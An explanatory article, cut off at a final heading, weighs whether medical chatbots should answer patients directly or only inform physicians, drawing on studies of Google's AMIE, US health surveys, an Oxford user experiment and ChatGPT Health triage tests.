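# Should medical chatbots answer patients directly or only inform a physician's decision?

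## In what ways can a chatbot, a patient and a physician be connected?

A medical chatbot is a computer program that talks with people about their health. Current ones run on large language models (LLMs), systems that learn from huge amounts of text and can interpret symptoms described in a person's own words and reply in ordinary prose. Some are general products, such as ChatGPT, that people also use for health questions. Hospitals and technology companies build others for clinical work. These can interview a patient, propose diagnoses and suggest treatment.

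*Generative AI as Third Agent* (Campos, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) draws the relationship as a triangle whose corners are patients and their caregivers, clinicians, and the LLM. Both groups use the LLM, which may help them talk to each other or come between them, as when someone diagnoses a cough with ChatGPT and never consults a professional. The triangle doesn't show when the physician sees the chatbot's advice, though. A physician who reads it an hour before the patient does is at the same corner as one who reads it a week after, but only the first can stop a bad recommendation from reaching the patient.

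### The steps of a consultation

A consultation has roughly five steps. The clinician takes a history, which covers the patient's symptoms, when they began, and the patient's past illnesses and medicines. From the history, an examination and perhaps some tests, the clinician forms a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. The clinician then makes a plan (more tests, a treatment, a referral), tells the patient, and follows up to see whether the plan worked. Triage often comes before the consultation, when someone decides how urgently the person needs care, and where. Under-triage means rating a case as less urgent than it is, and over-triage means rating it as more urgent.

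One party doesn't have to do all five tasks. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's research chatbot AMIE with 100 patients of a Boston primary care clinic. AMIE took the history, built a differential diagnosis, questioned the patient further to test it, and then presented possible diagnoses for the patient to discuss with a physician. The physician received the transcript and a summary, saw the patient as usual, and decided what to do. AMIE also drafted a plan, which the researchers kept for comparison and did not show to the patient or the physician. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) divided the work differently. Its version of AMIE took the history and drafted everything else, and a physician decided what the patient would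 hear.

The plan and the follow-up divide just as easily. PHTI's *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026), the report of a workshop that the Peterson Health Technology Institute held in Washington, uses the example of drugs for high blood pressure:

- At level 1 a device displays the readings and a clinician decides on the dose.
- At level 2 the AI recommends a change and a clinician must approve it.
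- At level 3 the AI instructs the patient to change the dose, following an approved algorithm, and clinicians step in only if a reading crosses a safety threshold.
- At level 4 the AI starts and adjusts prescriptions with no clinician involved.

In February 2026 PHTI placed most products on the market at levels 1 and 2 and described level 4 as hypothetical.

The physical examination is harder to hand over. A chatbot can ask whether a calf is swollen, but it cannot press on it.

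### A patient who may have a blood clot

Suppose a 58-year-old man became short of breath this morning, and his left calf has hurt for three days, which he blames on gardening. He may have a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks arteries in the lungs. According to the American College of Cardiology's *First AHA/ACC acute pulmonary embolism guideline* (2026), the clot typically forms in a deep vein of the leg or pelvis and travels through the heart. The risk rises after the age of 40, and the diagnosis is often difficult because many other conditions cause breathlessness and chest pain.

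Under the guideline, clinicians first estimate the probability of a clot from symptoms, risk factors and a physical examination. If it is below 50%, they order a blood test for D-dimer, a protein fragment left when a clot breaks down. A normal result makes an embolism unlikely. If the D-dimer is high, or the initial probability was above 50%, the patient needs imaging, normally a CT scan of the lung arteries.

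So no chatbot can rule out this clot by conversation. At most, it can triage the patient correctly. The NHS's *Pulmonary embolism* page lists calf pain and swelling among the signs of a clot, and advises anyone with sudden difficulty breathing to call 999 (the British emergency number) or go to an emergency department.

Physicians miss these clots too. *Pulmonary embolism*, a BMJ article by Maughan and colleagues, estimates that 12–36% of patients are misdiagnosed at their first evaluation in emergency departments or primary care clinics. England's Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB) identified late or missed diagnosis as a risk in several of the places where people first seek help. Involving a physician adds a chance of catching an error but doesn't guarantee it.

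Now suppose the AI dangerously under-triages the patient. It asks about the leg and records the answer, but it attributes the calf pain to a strained muscle and the breathlessness to a chest infection, and advises the patient to see a doctor if things have not improved in a few days.

### Six arrangements

Health services can connect the three parties in six main ways, listed here by how much the patient receives that no clinician has checked.

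| Arrangement | Who sees the AI's output first | When a clinician acts | Can the clinician still prevent the effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advises the physician only | The physician | Before the patient hears anything | Yes |
| AI interviews, physician approves the advice | The physician; the patient sees only questions | After the interview, before the advice goes out | Yes, except for harm from the wait |
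| AI talks under live supervision | Patient and supervisor together | During the conversation | Mostly: the supervisor can stop or correct the chat |
| AI prepares the patient before a visit | The patient | At the visit, hours or days later | Only if the patient has not yet acted on it |
| AI acts, clinicians check a sample | The patient | Usually afterwards, and only in sampled cases | Rarely for this patient, more often for later ones |
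| AI answers alone | The patient | Only if the patient seeks care | No |

When the AI advises only the physician, a mistaken suggestion reaches someone who can check it by examining the man's calf, counting his breaths and ordering a D-dimer test. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, threatens this safeguard. According to *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, the bias can persist even when the suggestion contradicts the clinician's own judgment. Overruling the AI can also create extra work and legal risk. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a specialist who takes a thyroid nodule for a harmless cyst while an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. If she ignores the flag, she has to document why, and she may be liable for the delay if the tool turns out to be right. But the AI's influence can also be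 useful. A doctor who had thought only of a chest infection might reconsider after seeing "pulmonary embolism" on the AI's list.

In Vedadi and colleagues' design, which they call asynchronous oversight, the AI interviews the patient first, and a physician later reviews the case and approves, edits or withholds the advice before the patient receives it. Until then the AI may not give individualized medical advice, which they define as a diagnosis or a recommendation for treatment, tests, referral or other management tailored to one person. General health information, such as a list of the usual signs of a clot, falls outside the definition. In the man's case, the physician reads about the breathlessness and the calf in the same transcript and can send him to hospital before the man reads anything about chest infections.

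This arrangement still has two weaknesses. The physician relies on what the interview collected, so if the AI had never asked about the leg, the transcript would contain only the man's breathlessness. The review also takes time. Read literally, the definition covers even "go to the emergency department", since that is a referral, so a service that follows it needs either an exception for emergencies or a physician who reviews the case within minutes.

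Vedadi and colleagues tested their design in a simulated consultation study, with AMIE running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. In this format, known in medical schools as an OSCE, trained actors play patients from written cases (60 in this study), and examiners score the clinician or the AI. Stutz and Harris (2025), in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*, acknowledge that actors are not an exact substitute for real patients. For example, the study could not measure the harm to the man with the sore calf if a clot grew while a message waited for approval.

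Under live supervision, a clinician watches the conversation as it happens and can stop it. Brodeur and colleagues ran their Boston trial this way from April to November 2025. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first 50 conversations and then on the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. A physician followed each chat through a shared screen, out of the patient's sight, with instructions to interrupt in four situations: an immediate risk of harm to the patient or someone else, serious distress over the chat, potential for clinical harm, or a request to end it. No supervisor had to stop a conversation, but supervisors did speak to patients in three cases, once to clarify symptoms and rule out a possible emergency, which the patient turned out not to have. The man with the sore calf needs someone to ask him that kind of question. We can infer little about his case from the absence of stops, however, because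 clinic staff had already judged that the patients in the trial did not need emergency care, and that screening should have excluded him. Live supervision also occupies a physician for the whole of every chat, so it is more useful as a safeguard in trials than as a way to save time.

The same trial also tested preparation before a visit, and a clinic could keep the preparation and drop the supervisor. The patient would then read a tentative list of diagnoses alone, up to five days before the appointment if the clinic kept to Boston's timetable. For a sore shoulder, the wait does little harm. But a man who sees "chest infection" at the top of his list may well feel reassured and wait for his appointment, while the physician who would have noticed his calf pain has not yet opened the transcript. Competent triage before the chat, or someone reading the transcript the same day, could catch the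 error.

In sampling review, clinicians read only a share of the AI's outputs, usually after these have reached patients. The reason, according to PHTI's discussion of mental health chatbots, is that human review of each message does not scale. If clinicians read one conversation in ten, there is a 90% chance that nobody reads this man's, and a reviewer who reads it a week later is too late to help him. Later patients can benefit, provided that someone corrects the system.

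A service can add alarms, as at PHTI's level 3. Alarms suit blood pressure because the cuff's reading does not depend on the AI's judgment. If the alarm depends on the AI's own assessment, an AI that has diagnosed the man with a chest infection will not raise it. Someone also has to choose what share to review and what threshold triggers the alarm. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, call it an "unclaimed decision" when nobody clearly takes responsibility for justifying such choices to the public.

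The last arrangement is direct answering, in which the AI gives the patient a diagnosis or advice that no clinician has checked for that patient. The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, contrasts it with messages in a hospital's patient portal, where a clinician still comes between the AI and the patient and bears the final responsibility. With direct answering, the only people who can catch the error are the man himself, a relative who insists on an ambulance, and a clinician he reaches after getting worse. But if the AI had been right, this would have been one of the fastest of the six arrangements, because the instruction to go to hospital immediately would have reached him within seconds, with no appointment or queue.

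### Why "human in the loop" does not say which arrangement is meant

Most of these arrangements could be called "human in the loop", a term for any set-up where a person must or can act on an AI system's output, but writers use it to mean quite different things. The legal scholar Nicholson Price, as summarized in The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), uses it to mean that individual clinicians review every recommendation. The AMA's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* uses it to mean that a physician makes the final call, in a passage about insurers that use AI to deny coverage. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) uses it only for the middle of its three levels of autonomy, although clinicians confirm every decision at the lowest level too. *Clinical AI in Radiology* includes in the loop radiologists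 who label training images, though they may never deal with the patients whose scans the finished system reads.

The products that Brodeur and colleagues compare vary just as much. A physician rates each reply from Mo, Alan Health's chatbot, within 15 minutes. The team behind Therabot, a therapy chatbot, monitored all its responses and contacted patients when one was inappropriate. Hippocratic AI's agents hand over to nurses, but they only do low-risk tasks that involve no diagnosis. All three products involve a human, but a correction from Mo's physician or Therabot's team can arrive after the patient has read the reply. That delay hardly matters for a sore throat, but it might for a blood clot.

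The American Medical Informatics Association's (AMIA's) *Proposed Policy Positions* calls the phrase "widely endorsed but poorly defined" and splits it into four loops: design, clinical use, governance, and learning after deployment. An AMIA diagram adds a scale. With a human *in* the loop, a person approves before anything happens; with a human *on* the loop, the AI acts while a person supervises and intervenes if needed; with a human *out of* the loop, nobody reviews the action. The scale is better, but "on the loop" still seems to fit both the Boston supervisor, who could interrupt within seconds, and a clinician who reads a sample of last week's chats.

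The difference also matters in court. A malpractice case depends on the standard of care, which is what a reasonably careful clinician would do in the same situation. A physician who sees a message before it is sent is in a very different situation from one who learns of it a week later.

An effective check depends on more than timing. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarizes a commentary by Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen, who say that meaningful oversight requires a clinician to have knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical ability to intervene. On that basis, a review is meaningful if a clinician with the time, information and authority to reject a specific output for a specific patient examines it before it takes effect. Sampling outputs afterwards cannot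 meet that definition, however careful the reviewers are. Approval in advance can, but not when a physician clears the breathless man's message in ten seconds with forty more waiting.

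## Why let a chatbot answer patients without a physician?

Some physicians accept chatbots answering patients directly. In *Take It From a Doctor*, Rodman (2026), an internist who directs AI programs at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, wrote that it is OK to get medical advice from AI. The case for direct answering has four parts: many people have no physician to review a chatbot's answers, the best systems now match physicians, adults may seek advice where they like, and there are too few physicians to check every answer.

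### When the alternative is no physician

Many Americans already get health answers from AI. The health policy research group KFF (2026) polled 1,343 US adults in late February and early March 2026. In the previous year, 32% had asked an AI tool about their physical or mental health, while 80% had asked a health professional and 68% had used a search engine. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) reports that 25% of the 5,660 adults Gallup surveyed in late 2025 had used AI for health questions.

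Both surveys asked users for their reasons. The KFF column below shows the share who called each item a "major reason" over the past year, and the West Health column shows the share who gave it as a reason at all in the past 30 days.

| Reason for asking an AI | KFF | West Health |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted a quick answer | 65% | 71% |
| Wanted to look things up before seeing a provider | 41% | 59% |
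| Preferred to ask privately (KFF), or too embarrassed to ask a person (West Health) | 36% | 18% |
| Could not afford a visit | 19% | 14% |
| Had no provider or could not get to one | 18% | 16% |
| Wanted help outside office hours | – | 42% |
| Had felt dismissed by a provider | – | 21% |

Most people wanted speed, and roughly one in five had trouble getting or paying for a visit. This trouble was more common among young and poor users. In KFF's poll, 38% of users under 30 said a major reason they used AI for health was that they had no provider or couldn't get an appointment, compared with 6% of users aged 50 and over. In the Gallup survey, 32% of users with incomes below $24,000 said they could not pay for a visit, compared with 2% of those earning $180,000 or more. KFF's subgroup figures are rough because its sample included only 458 people who had used AI for health.

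One argument for letting chatbots answer patients directly is that it is unfair to compare a chatbot with a good physician when the patient would not have seen one. Even well-connected people struggle to find a doctor. Kolata (2026), in *A.I. Is Making Doctors Answer a Question*, reports that a new faculty member asked Isaac Kohane, who chairs biomedical informatics at Harvard Medical School, to recommend a primary care doctor in Boston. Kohane could not find a practice that was taking new patients.

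Robert Shpiner, a physician at UCLA, gave a similar explanation in "Why patients ask the chatbot first", a July 2026 commentary in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. "The attraction is not that the tool is wise but that it is available," he wrote, in a passage quoted in Patient Care Online's *Rethinking the Physician Response to Patient AI Use, With Robert Shpiner, MD* (2026). In his view, patients' trust depends on practical things, such as how soon they can get an appointment and how fast someone answers their messages. He would like medical practices to offer their own chatbot but have someone read the overnight conversations within a day or so, much as emergency department nurses go through the previous day's discharges. Under that system, the man with the sore calf would still read the wrong advice first, but he would probably get a phone call the next day.

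The comparison with no care also doesn't fit everyone. In the Gallup survey, 14% of recent users said that the AI's advice had led them to skip a visit they would otherwise have made. For them, the chatbot should be compared with that visit. (West Health projects this to 14 million adults, which is hard to reconcile with its own estimate of 66 million users, since 14% of 66 million is about 9 million.) Some of those visits were probably unnecessary, and skipping them saved time and money. We can't tell from the survey how many would have revealed something serious.

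A patient may still need tests or a prescription after a chatbot answers. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, a 2026 *Nature* paper on AMIE, includes a plan that the system wrote for an invented patient with headaches and a suspected pheochromocytoma, a rare tumor that can cause dangerously high blood pressure. The plan calls for an electrocardiogram, several blood tests, a 24-hour urine collection and possibly a CT scan, then a referral to a surgeon if the tests confirm the tumor. Someone who turned to a chatbot because he could not afford a visit probably can't afford any of this either. Direct answering helps him most when he can act on the answer himself, for example by resting at home or by calling an ambulance, which matters a lot if he has a blood clot.

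Another worry is that health services will use the chatbot to replace staff in poorer areas, so that richer patients keep their physicians and poorer ones get the unreviewed service. Marzyeh Ghassemi, who leads a machine learning group at MIT, told Kolata that health systems already seem to use AI mostly to raise profits, and her examples included "replacing frontline care staff for disadvantaged patients." But a chatbot can also help patients reach staff sooner. At Northwestern University, the reflux specialist John Pandolfino built one that sorts patients who want to see him. Those with worrying symptoms see a doctor right away, and the rest get a call from a nurse practitioner or physician assistant within a week. Patients used to wait as long as six months. He concedes that a small minority feel they are getting second-rate care.

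### How AMIE compares with physicians

Quick access to a chatbot benefits patients only if its advice is good. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 primary care physicians with an early version of AMIE, which ran on PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023. For each of 159 written cases from Canada, the United Kingdom and India, a trained actor had separate text chats with AMIE and a physician, in random order and without knowing which was which. AMIE and the physician then each wrote a differential diagnosis, and specialist physicians graded the diagnoses and the conversations.

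The main measure was top-*k* accuracy, the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis appears among the first *k* on the list. AMIE did better than the physicians at every *k* from 1 to 10. Its longer lists helped at larger values of *k*, because the physicians named only about five conditions on average, but it also led at *k* = 1, where list length makes no difference. The specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 aspects of the consultation, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26.

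AMIE's lead was statistically significant at every *k* only in respiratory and internal medicine, and it had no lead in obstetrics, gynecology and urology. Tu and colleagues also had AMIE diagnose from transcripts of the physicians' chats. According to an automated grader, the resulting lists of diagnoses were about as accurate as those from AMIE's own interviews. AMIE was therefore about as good as the physicians at asking questions and better at interpreting the answers. This slightly weakens the case for direct answering, because a clinic could get the same diagnostic benefit by having a physician do the interview and the AI read the transcript. But the patient would then need a physician, which brings back the problem of access.

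Critics have two good objections to this design. Physicians rarely diagnose strangers by text chat, as Tu and colleagues acknowledge, so the format may have favored the AI. Also, actors know their symptoms from a script, but real people using chatbots often leave out facts needed for the diagnosis, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* (2026).

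Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, addressed the first complaint by moving AMIE to live video. This version ran on Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro and divided the work among three programs. One talked with the patient, one kept track of the diagnosis and what to ask next, and one watched and listened for signs such as a cough or a change in mood. Fifteen actors played patients in 100 cases, consulting AMIE by video, AMIE by text, and ten physicians by video. Twenty other physicians graded the consultations and rated AMIE by video as good as or better than the ten physicians at history-taking, diagnosis, management, and physical observation and examination.

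The actors' preferences were less one-sided than in the earlier study. They preferred AMIE's way of assessing and explaining their condition, but preferred the physicians for rapport and partnership, even though the physicians had to keep their cameras off, a rule meant to be fair to AMIE, which had no face. The two studies used different physicians, models and cases, so they can only be compared loosely, but the difference suggests that typing had kept physicians from showing some of what they do well.

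Video also partly addresses the complaint that nobody examines the body. AMIE could guide an actor through a pronator drift test, in which a patient holds both arms out and the examiner checks whether one sinks, a sign of weakness. But Nagda and colleagues had to choose signs that an actor can imitate, such as wincing when he presses his calf, which ruled out signs like swelling. They also left out children, skin problems, hospital inpatients and intimate examinations, and report that AMIE still had trouble with fine anatomical detail and very fast movements.

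Tests of newer general-purpose models have also used invented patients. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on 150 cases, all of them synthetic. The Boston trial with real clinic patients gives some idea of how much this matters. Brodeur and colleagues asked both patients and independent physicians to rate AMIE on empathy, understanding the patient's concerns, addressing those concerns, and looking after the patient's welfare. The physicians gave higher ratings than the patients on all four. Still, patients trusted AI more after using AMIE than before, and their trust remained higher after they had seen their own doctor.

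Hardly anyone outside a study can use AMIE. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese) reports that 61% of recent users asked a general chatbot such as ChatGPT or Copilot, and 55% used the AI summaries in web searches. The best general models of late 2026 are far stronger than PaLM 2, so AMIE's 2025 scores may well understate what a good chatbot can now do. But a search summary answers the question as typed, without taking a history, so the man who types "short of breath, chest infection?" may never mention his leg.

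### Information without a gatekeeper

Some people who could see a physician would rather not ask one first. In KFF's poll, 28% of users said a major reason for using AI was that they received test results before they could discuss them with a provider. Others want privacy or have felt dismissed in the past. An adult may read a medical textbook or ask a friend who is a nurse without anyone's permission, so why should a chatbot's reply need a physician's approval? Asking a chatbot also need not weaken a patient's position with the doctor, since 46% of people who had used AI for health questions told Gallup that it made them more confident in talking with a provider.

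The comparison with a textbook is limited because a textbook does not diagnose its reader. Someone who gets individualized medical advice has to judge both whether the medicine is right and whether the AI has understood their case. Naheed Ali, a physician quoted in *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026), gives the example of a person who is always tired and asks which supplements might help. The chatbot will probably list iron, B12 and vitamin D. The person is free to choose among them but may never learn that thyroid disease, sleep apnea or depression could be the cause. This seems to be a fault of the product more than of the principle of letting chatbots answer patients directly, since a better chatbot would ask about the tiredness before recommending anything.

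Users are already fairly skeptical, which supports the argument from autonomy. Only 4% of the recent users in Gallup's survey strongly trusted the accuracy of what they read, and 11% said an AI had given them advice they believed was unsafe. However, people can only report the unsafe advice they recognize, and they may not recognize it when it sounds as sensible as "You probably have a chest infection."

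Using chatbots for health can also put patients' privacy at risk. KFF found that 41% of those who used AI for health had uploaded personal medical information, such as test results or doctors' notes, although 77% of all adults were concerned about the privacy of such data. In *When Patients Share Everything With an AI Chatbot*, Ajunwa, Parikh and Cohen (2026) warn that people who upload their records unfiltered risk privacy violations and discrimination.

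Autonomy is a good reason to let people open ChatGPT at home, but a poor reason for a clinic to send patients to a chatbot when they asked for a doctor. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 72% of US adults consider it extremely or very important that a provider tell them about using AI in their care. In the same Pew research, 53% felt they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their care (Gleeson, 2026, *53% of US adults feel they have no say*).

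### Physician time as a ceiling

OpenAI says that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health questions each week, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patients are checking physicians against AI, causing frustration*. If a physician spent two minutes checking one answer for each of them, the checking would take 10 million hours a week, the full working time of 250,000 physicians at 40 hours each. Requiring physicians to approve every answer would therefore mean far fewer answers or far quicker approvals, whereas physicians' time wouldn't limit how many patients a chatbot could answer directly.

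Many questions don't need a physician because they are general, such as what a condition is or what a word in a lab report means. But in KFF's poll, 16% of adults had used AI in the past year to help decide whether to seek medical care for a physical problem. That is more than half of those who had asked it about their physical health. These are triage questions, where a wrong answer can do the most harm. A service could send only the risky cases to clinicians, but if the AI picks them out, this safeguard, like an alarm that depends on the AI's own assessment, can miss the cases the AI misjudges.

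A chatbot's mistakes can also reach many people. If one in 10,000 of those weekly users received dangerously false reassurance, that would be 30,000 people a week. A flaw in a popular model can affect everyone who asks a similar question, whereas a physician's blind spot endangers only her own patients. But a developer who finds the flaw can correct it for everyone at once. Chatbots can also pick up prejudices from medicine, and one study found that they might pay less attention to women or to people who make spelling mistakes. Rodman told Kolata that researchers can measure such a bias in an AI and then reduce it, which he considers much harder with human doctors.

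The scale argument also suits the companies that sell the answers, since an answer costs less to provide when no physician is involved. Ghassemi's list of profitable uses includes advertising medication, and a patient reading a chatbot's recommendation alone can't easily tell whether someone paid for it. Google employees built AMIE and ran the studies that compare it with physicians, and Rodman was once a visiting researcher at Google. Physicians have a financial interest in the outcome too, and these commercial ties don't make the results wrong, but they are a good reason to want trials by people who don't sell the product.

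Physicians offer patients more than answers. Lee Schwamm, a neurologist at Yale, told Kolata that a doctor wants to look someone in the eye when explaining that they have ten years to live, or six months. Joshua Steinberg, a primary care physician in Binghamton, New York, said he would remain the expert on his own patients even if an AI had read all the medical literature. These points are convincing for a patient who has known the same doctor for years, but less so for someone who has no doctor, or whose doctor, as Shpiner complains, has 15 minutes and spends them looking at a screen.

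### What Americans tell pollsters

*Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, conducted in June 2026. People were most open to AI where the stakes seemed low. For translation, 78% would accept it, and two thirds of those wanted a human to do a final review. About half or more would accept AI to analyze and explain scans and lab results if a human reviewed the work. Only 5% would let AI decide insurance claims alone, and similarly few would let it make diagnoses alone.

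When Pew asked Americans about AI in their own diagnosis and treatment, 60% said they would be uncomfortable with it and 30% said they would be comfortable. They were almost evenly divided on whether AI would lead to better health (37%) or worse (36%). According to *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026), 47% expected AI to worsen relationships between patients and providers, while 10% expected it to improve them. More expected access to improve (31%) than to decline (20%).

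The question about comfort concerned a provider who relies on AI, so it doesn't directly measure what people think of a chatbot they chose themselves. Still, the breakdown by income is a problem for the access argument, since only 22% of lower-income adults were comfortable with AI in their diagnosis and treatment, compared with 43% of higher-income adults. Young adults show a similar tension. In KFF's poll, they were the most likely to use AI for mental health advice and to say they had no provider or could not get an appointment. But in Pew's, 45% of adults under 30 expected AI to make patients' health worse, up from 29% in 2022. Many of the people whom direct answering is supposed to help seem to regard it as a stopgap. When Gallup asked in 2026 where people would most like to get health information, 73% chose their doctor, TechTarget reports.

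## What happens when people ask a chatbot about their symptoms on their own?

In the AMIE studies, actors with scripts talked to a system Google built to interview patients. At home, people mostly use a general chatbot and decide for themselves what to mention. They may get bad advice because the model misjudges their case, or good advice may not come across in the conversation. Two 2026 studies in *Nature Medicine* examined these problems, one with members of the public and one with written cases.

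### The Oxford experiment

Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a randomized experiment with 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024 (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as one about a student who gets a terrible headache at the cinema, and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each scenario. Participants imagined being the patient, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had in mind.

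The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most was a search engine or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups produced 600 answers.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

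So the models lost most of their skill at diagnosis in conversation with users. Conversation explains less of the poor results for the course of action, because the 2024 models got it wrong in 44% of cases even when they had every fact. If users had told the models everything and followed the advice exactly, they would have chosen correctly only about 56% of the time, up from about 43%.

### How a correct answer gets lost

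Information is first lost when the user describes the problem. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that the opening message left out important information in 16 of them. Users mentioned more symptoms later in seven of those 16 conversations, sometimes in response to a question from the model, but not in the other nine.

Two participants had the same scenario, a bleed around the brain that causes a sudden severe headache and a stiff neck. They wrote similar messages, but the chatbot advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care. Bean and colleagues treat this as an inconsistency in the model. StatsChat (2026), a New Zealand statistics blog, points out that the participant told to get emergency care had stressed how suddenly the headache began, while the other had not mentioned it. Both explanations seem partly right. The missing fact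 was important, but a doctor would have asked about it. Learning what to ask is a large part of medical training.

Danielle Bitterman, who studies conversations between patients and AI at Mass General Brigham, suggested a reason for this weakness in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). Models learn mostly from textbooks and from case reports, which already contain the facts that turned out to matter, and they get much less practice in the free-form decisions that doctors learn to make through experience.

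The models sometimes made mistakes even with enough information. Two focused on a minor phrase in the user's message, in one case "Saudi Arabia". Another gave a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation. By the end of the chats, GPT-4o had mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of cases, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%, all well below their rates when tested without users.

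The rest of the loss came when users chose among the suggestions. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were correct. Users put an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, so they chose barely better than at random. Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* adds that participants did not always notice or remember the right diagnosis when the chatbot mentioned it. One participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

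The man with the sore calf could go wrong at each of these points. He might mention only his breathing, and the chatbot might not ask about his legs. If it then listed a chest infection, asthma and a pulmonary embolism, he would probably choose one he had heard of.

The usual ways of testing medical AI did not predict these failures. Bean and colleagues gave the models multiple-choice medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% where its human users scored below 20%. They also repeated the experiment with other AI models playing the patients. These simulated patients chose the right action in 57.3% of cases and named a relevant condition in 60.7%, far more often than the human participants. Their scores in a given scenario predicted human performance weakly or not at all.

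The experiment has two important limits. The participants were healthy people who read about symptoms on a screen. A sick person knows where it hurts without having to remember a text, but may also be frightened. The models are also more than two years old. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to know more medicine but are unsure whether users would benefit.

### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

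OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, on January 7, 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues started testing it two days later for their paper *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). According to their log, ChatGPT Health ran on GPT-5 mini, a smaller model. They wrote 60 vignettes (short written cases), two for each of 30 medical scenarios. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as lab results and vital signs.

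They then submitted each vignette under 16 conditions, for a total of 960 responses. The conditions combined four details that should not change the advice: the patient's gender, whether the patient was Black or white, whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and whether something made it hard to get care. Race and gender had no statistically significant effect, although the sample was too small to rule out a sizable difference by race.

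Three physicians decided how urgent each case was. Half of the vignettes had a single right answer, and the table shows how ChatGPT Health did on those.

| Right answer | Responses | Correct | Under-triaged | Over-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| See a doctor in the next few weeks | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
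| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

The headline figure of 52% rests on only two scenarios: a worsening asthma attack, and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 under-triaged responses. ChatGPT Health often noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences and recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. When a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, Ramaswamy and colleagues added a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses to these added scenarios. The researchers concluded that it recognizes textbook emergencies but misses those that depend on how an illness is developing. This is plausible, but two scenarios are limited evidence for it.

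Another vignette resembles the case of the man with the sore calf. It describes a calf swollen after a long flight, possibly from a clot, and the physicians accepted either seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours or going to the emergency department. In the 12 scenarios of this kind, ChatGPT Health almost never recommended less urgent care than the physicians accepted. However, none of the scenarios combined calf symptoms with sudden breathlessness, so we can't tell from the study what ChatGPT Health would have advised him.

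The over-triage figure may be more relevant to ordinary users. When the patient could safely stay at home, ChatGPT Health recommended too much care in 34% of responses if the vignette included lab results or other findings, and in 95% if it did not. Few people asking about a sore throat have lab results. Unneeded appointments cost money and take up places that other patients need, but they are clearly less dangerous than a missed emergency.

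OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the test's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to Medical Economics, the company argued that it had built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. The test did exclude such questions, because its prompt required ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message, answer with one letter from A to D, and choose a letter even if it would normally ask something first.

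Ramaswamy and colleagues reply that their vignettes were complete and well organized, so real users, who leave things out, are unlikely to get better results. The Oxford experiment supports the claim that users leave things out. But a chatbot that is allowed to ask questions can recover some of the missing information, so error rates in real use could be lower than the ones they measured. One of the journal's reviewers pointed out that most of the 16 conditions barely changed the answers, so the 960 responses amount to far fewer than 960 separate tests.

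### A repeat with newer models

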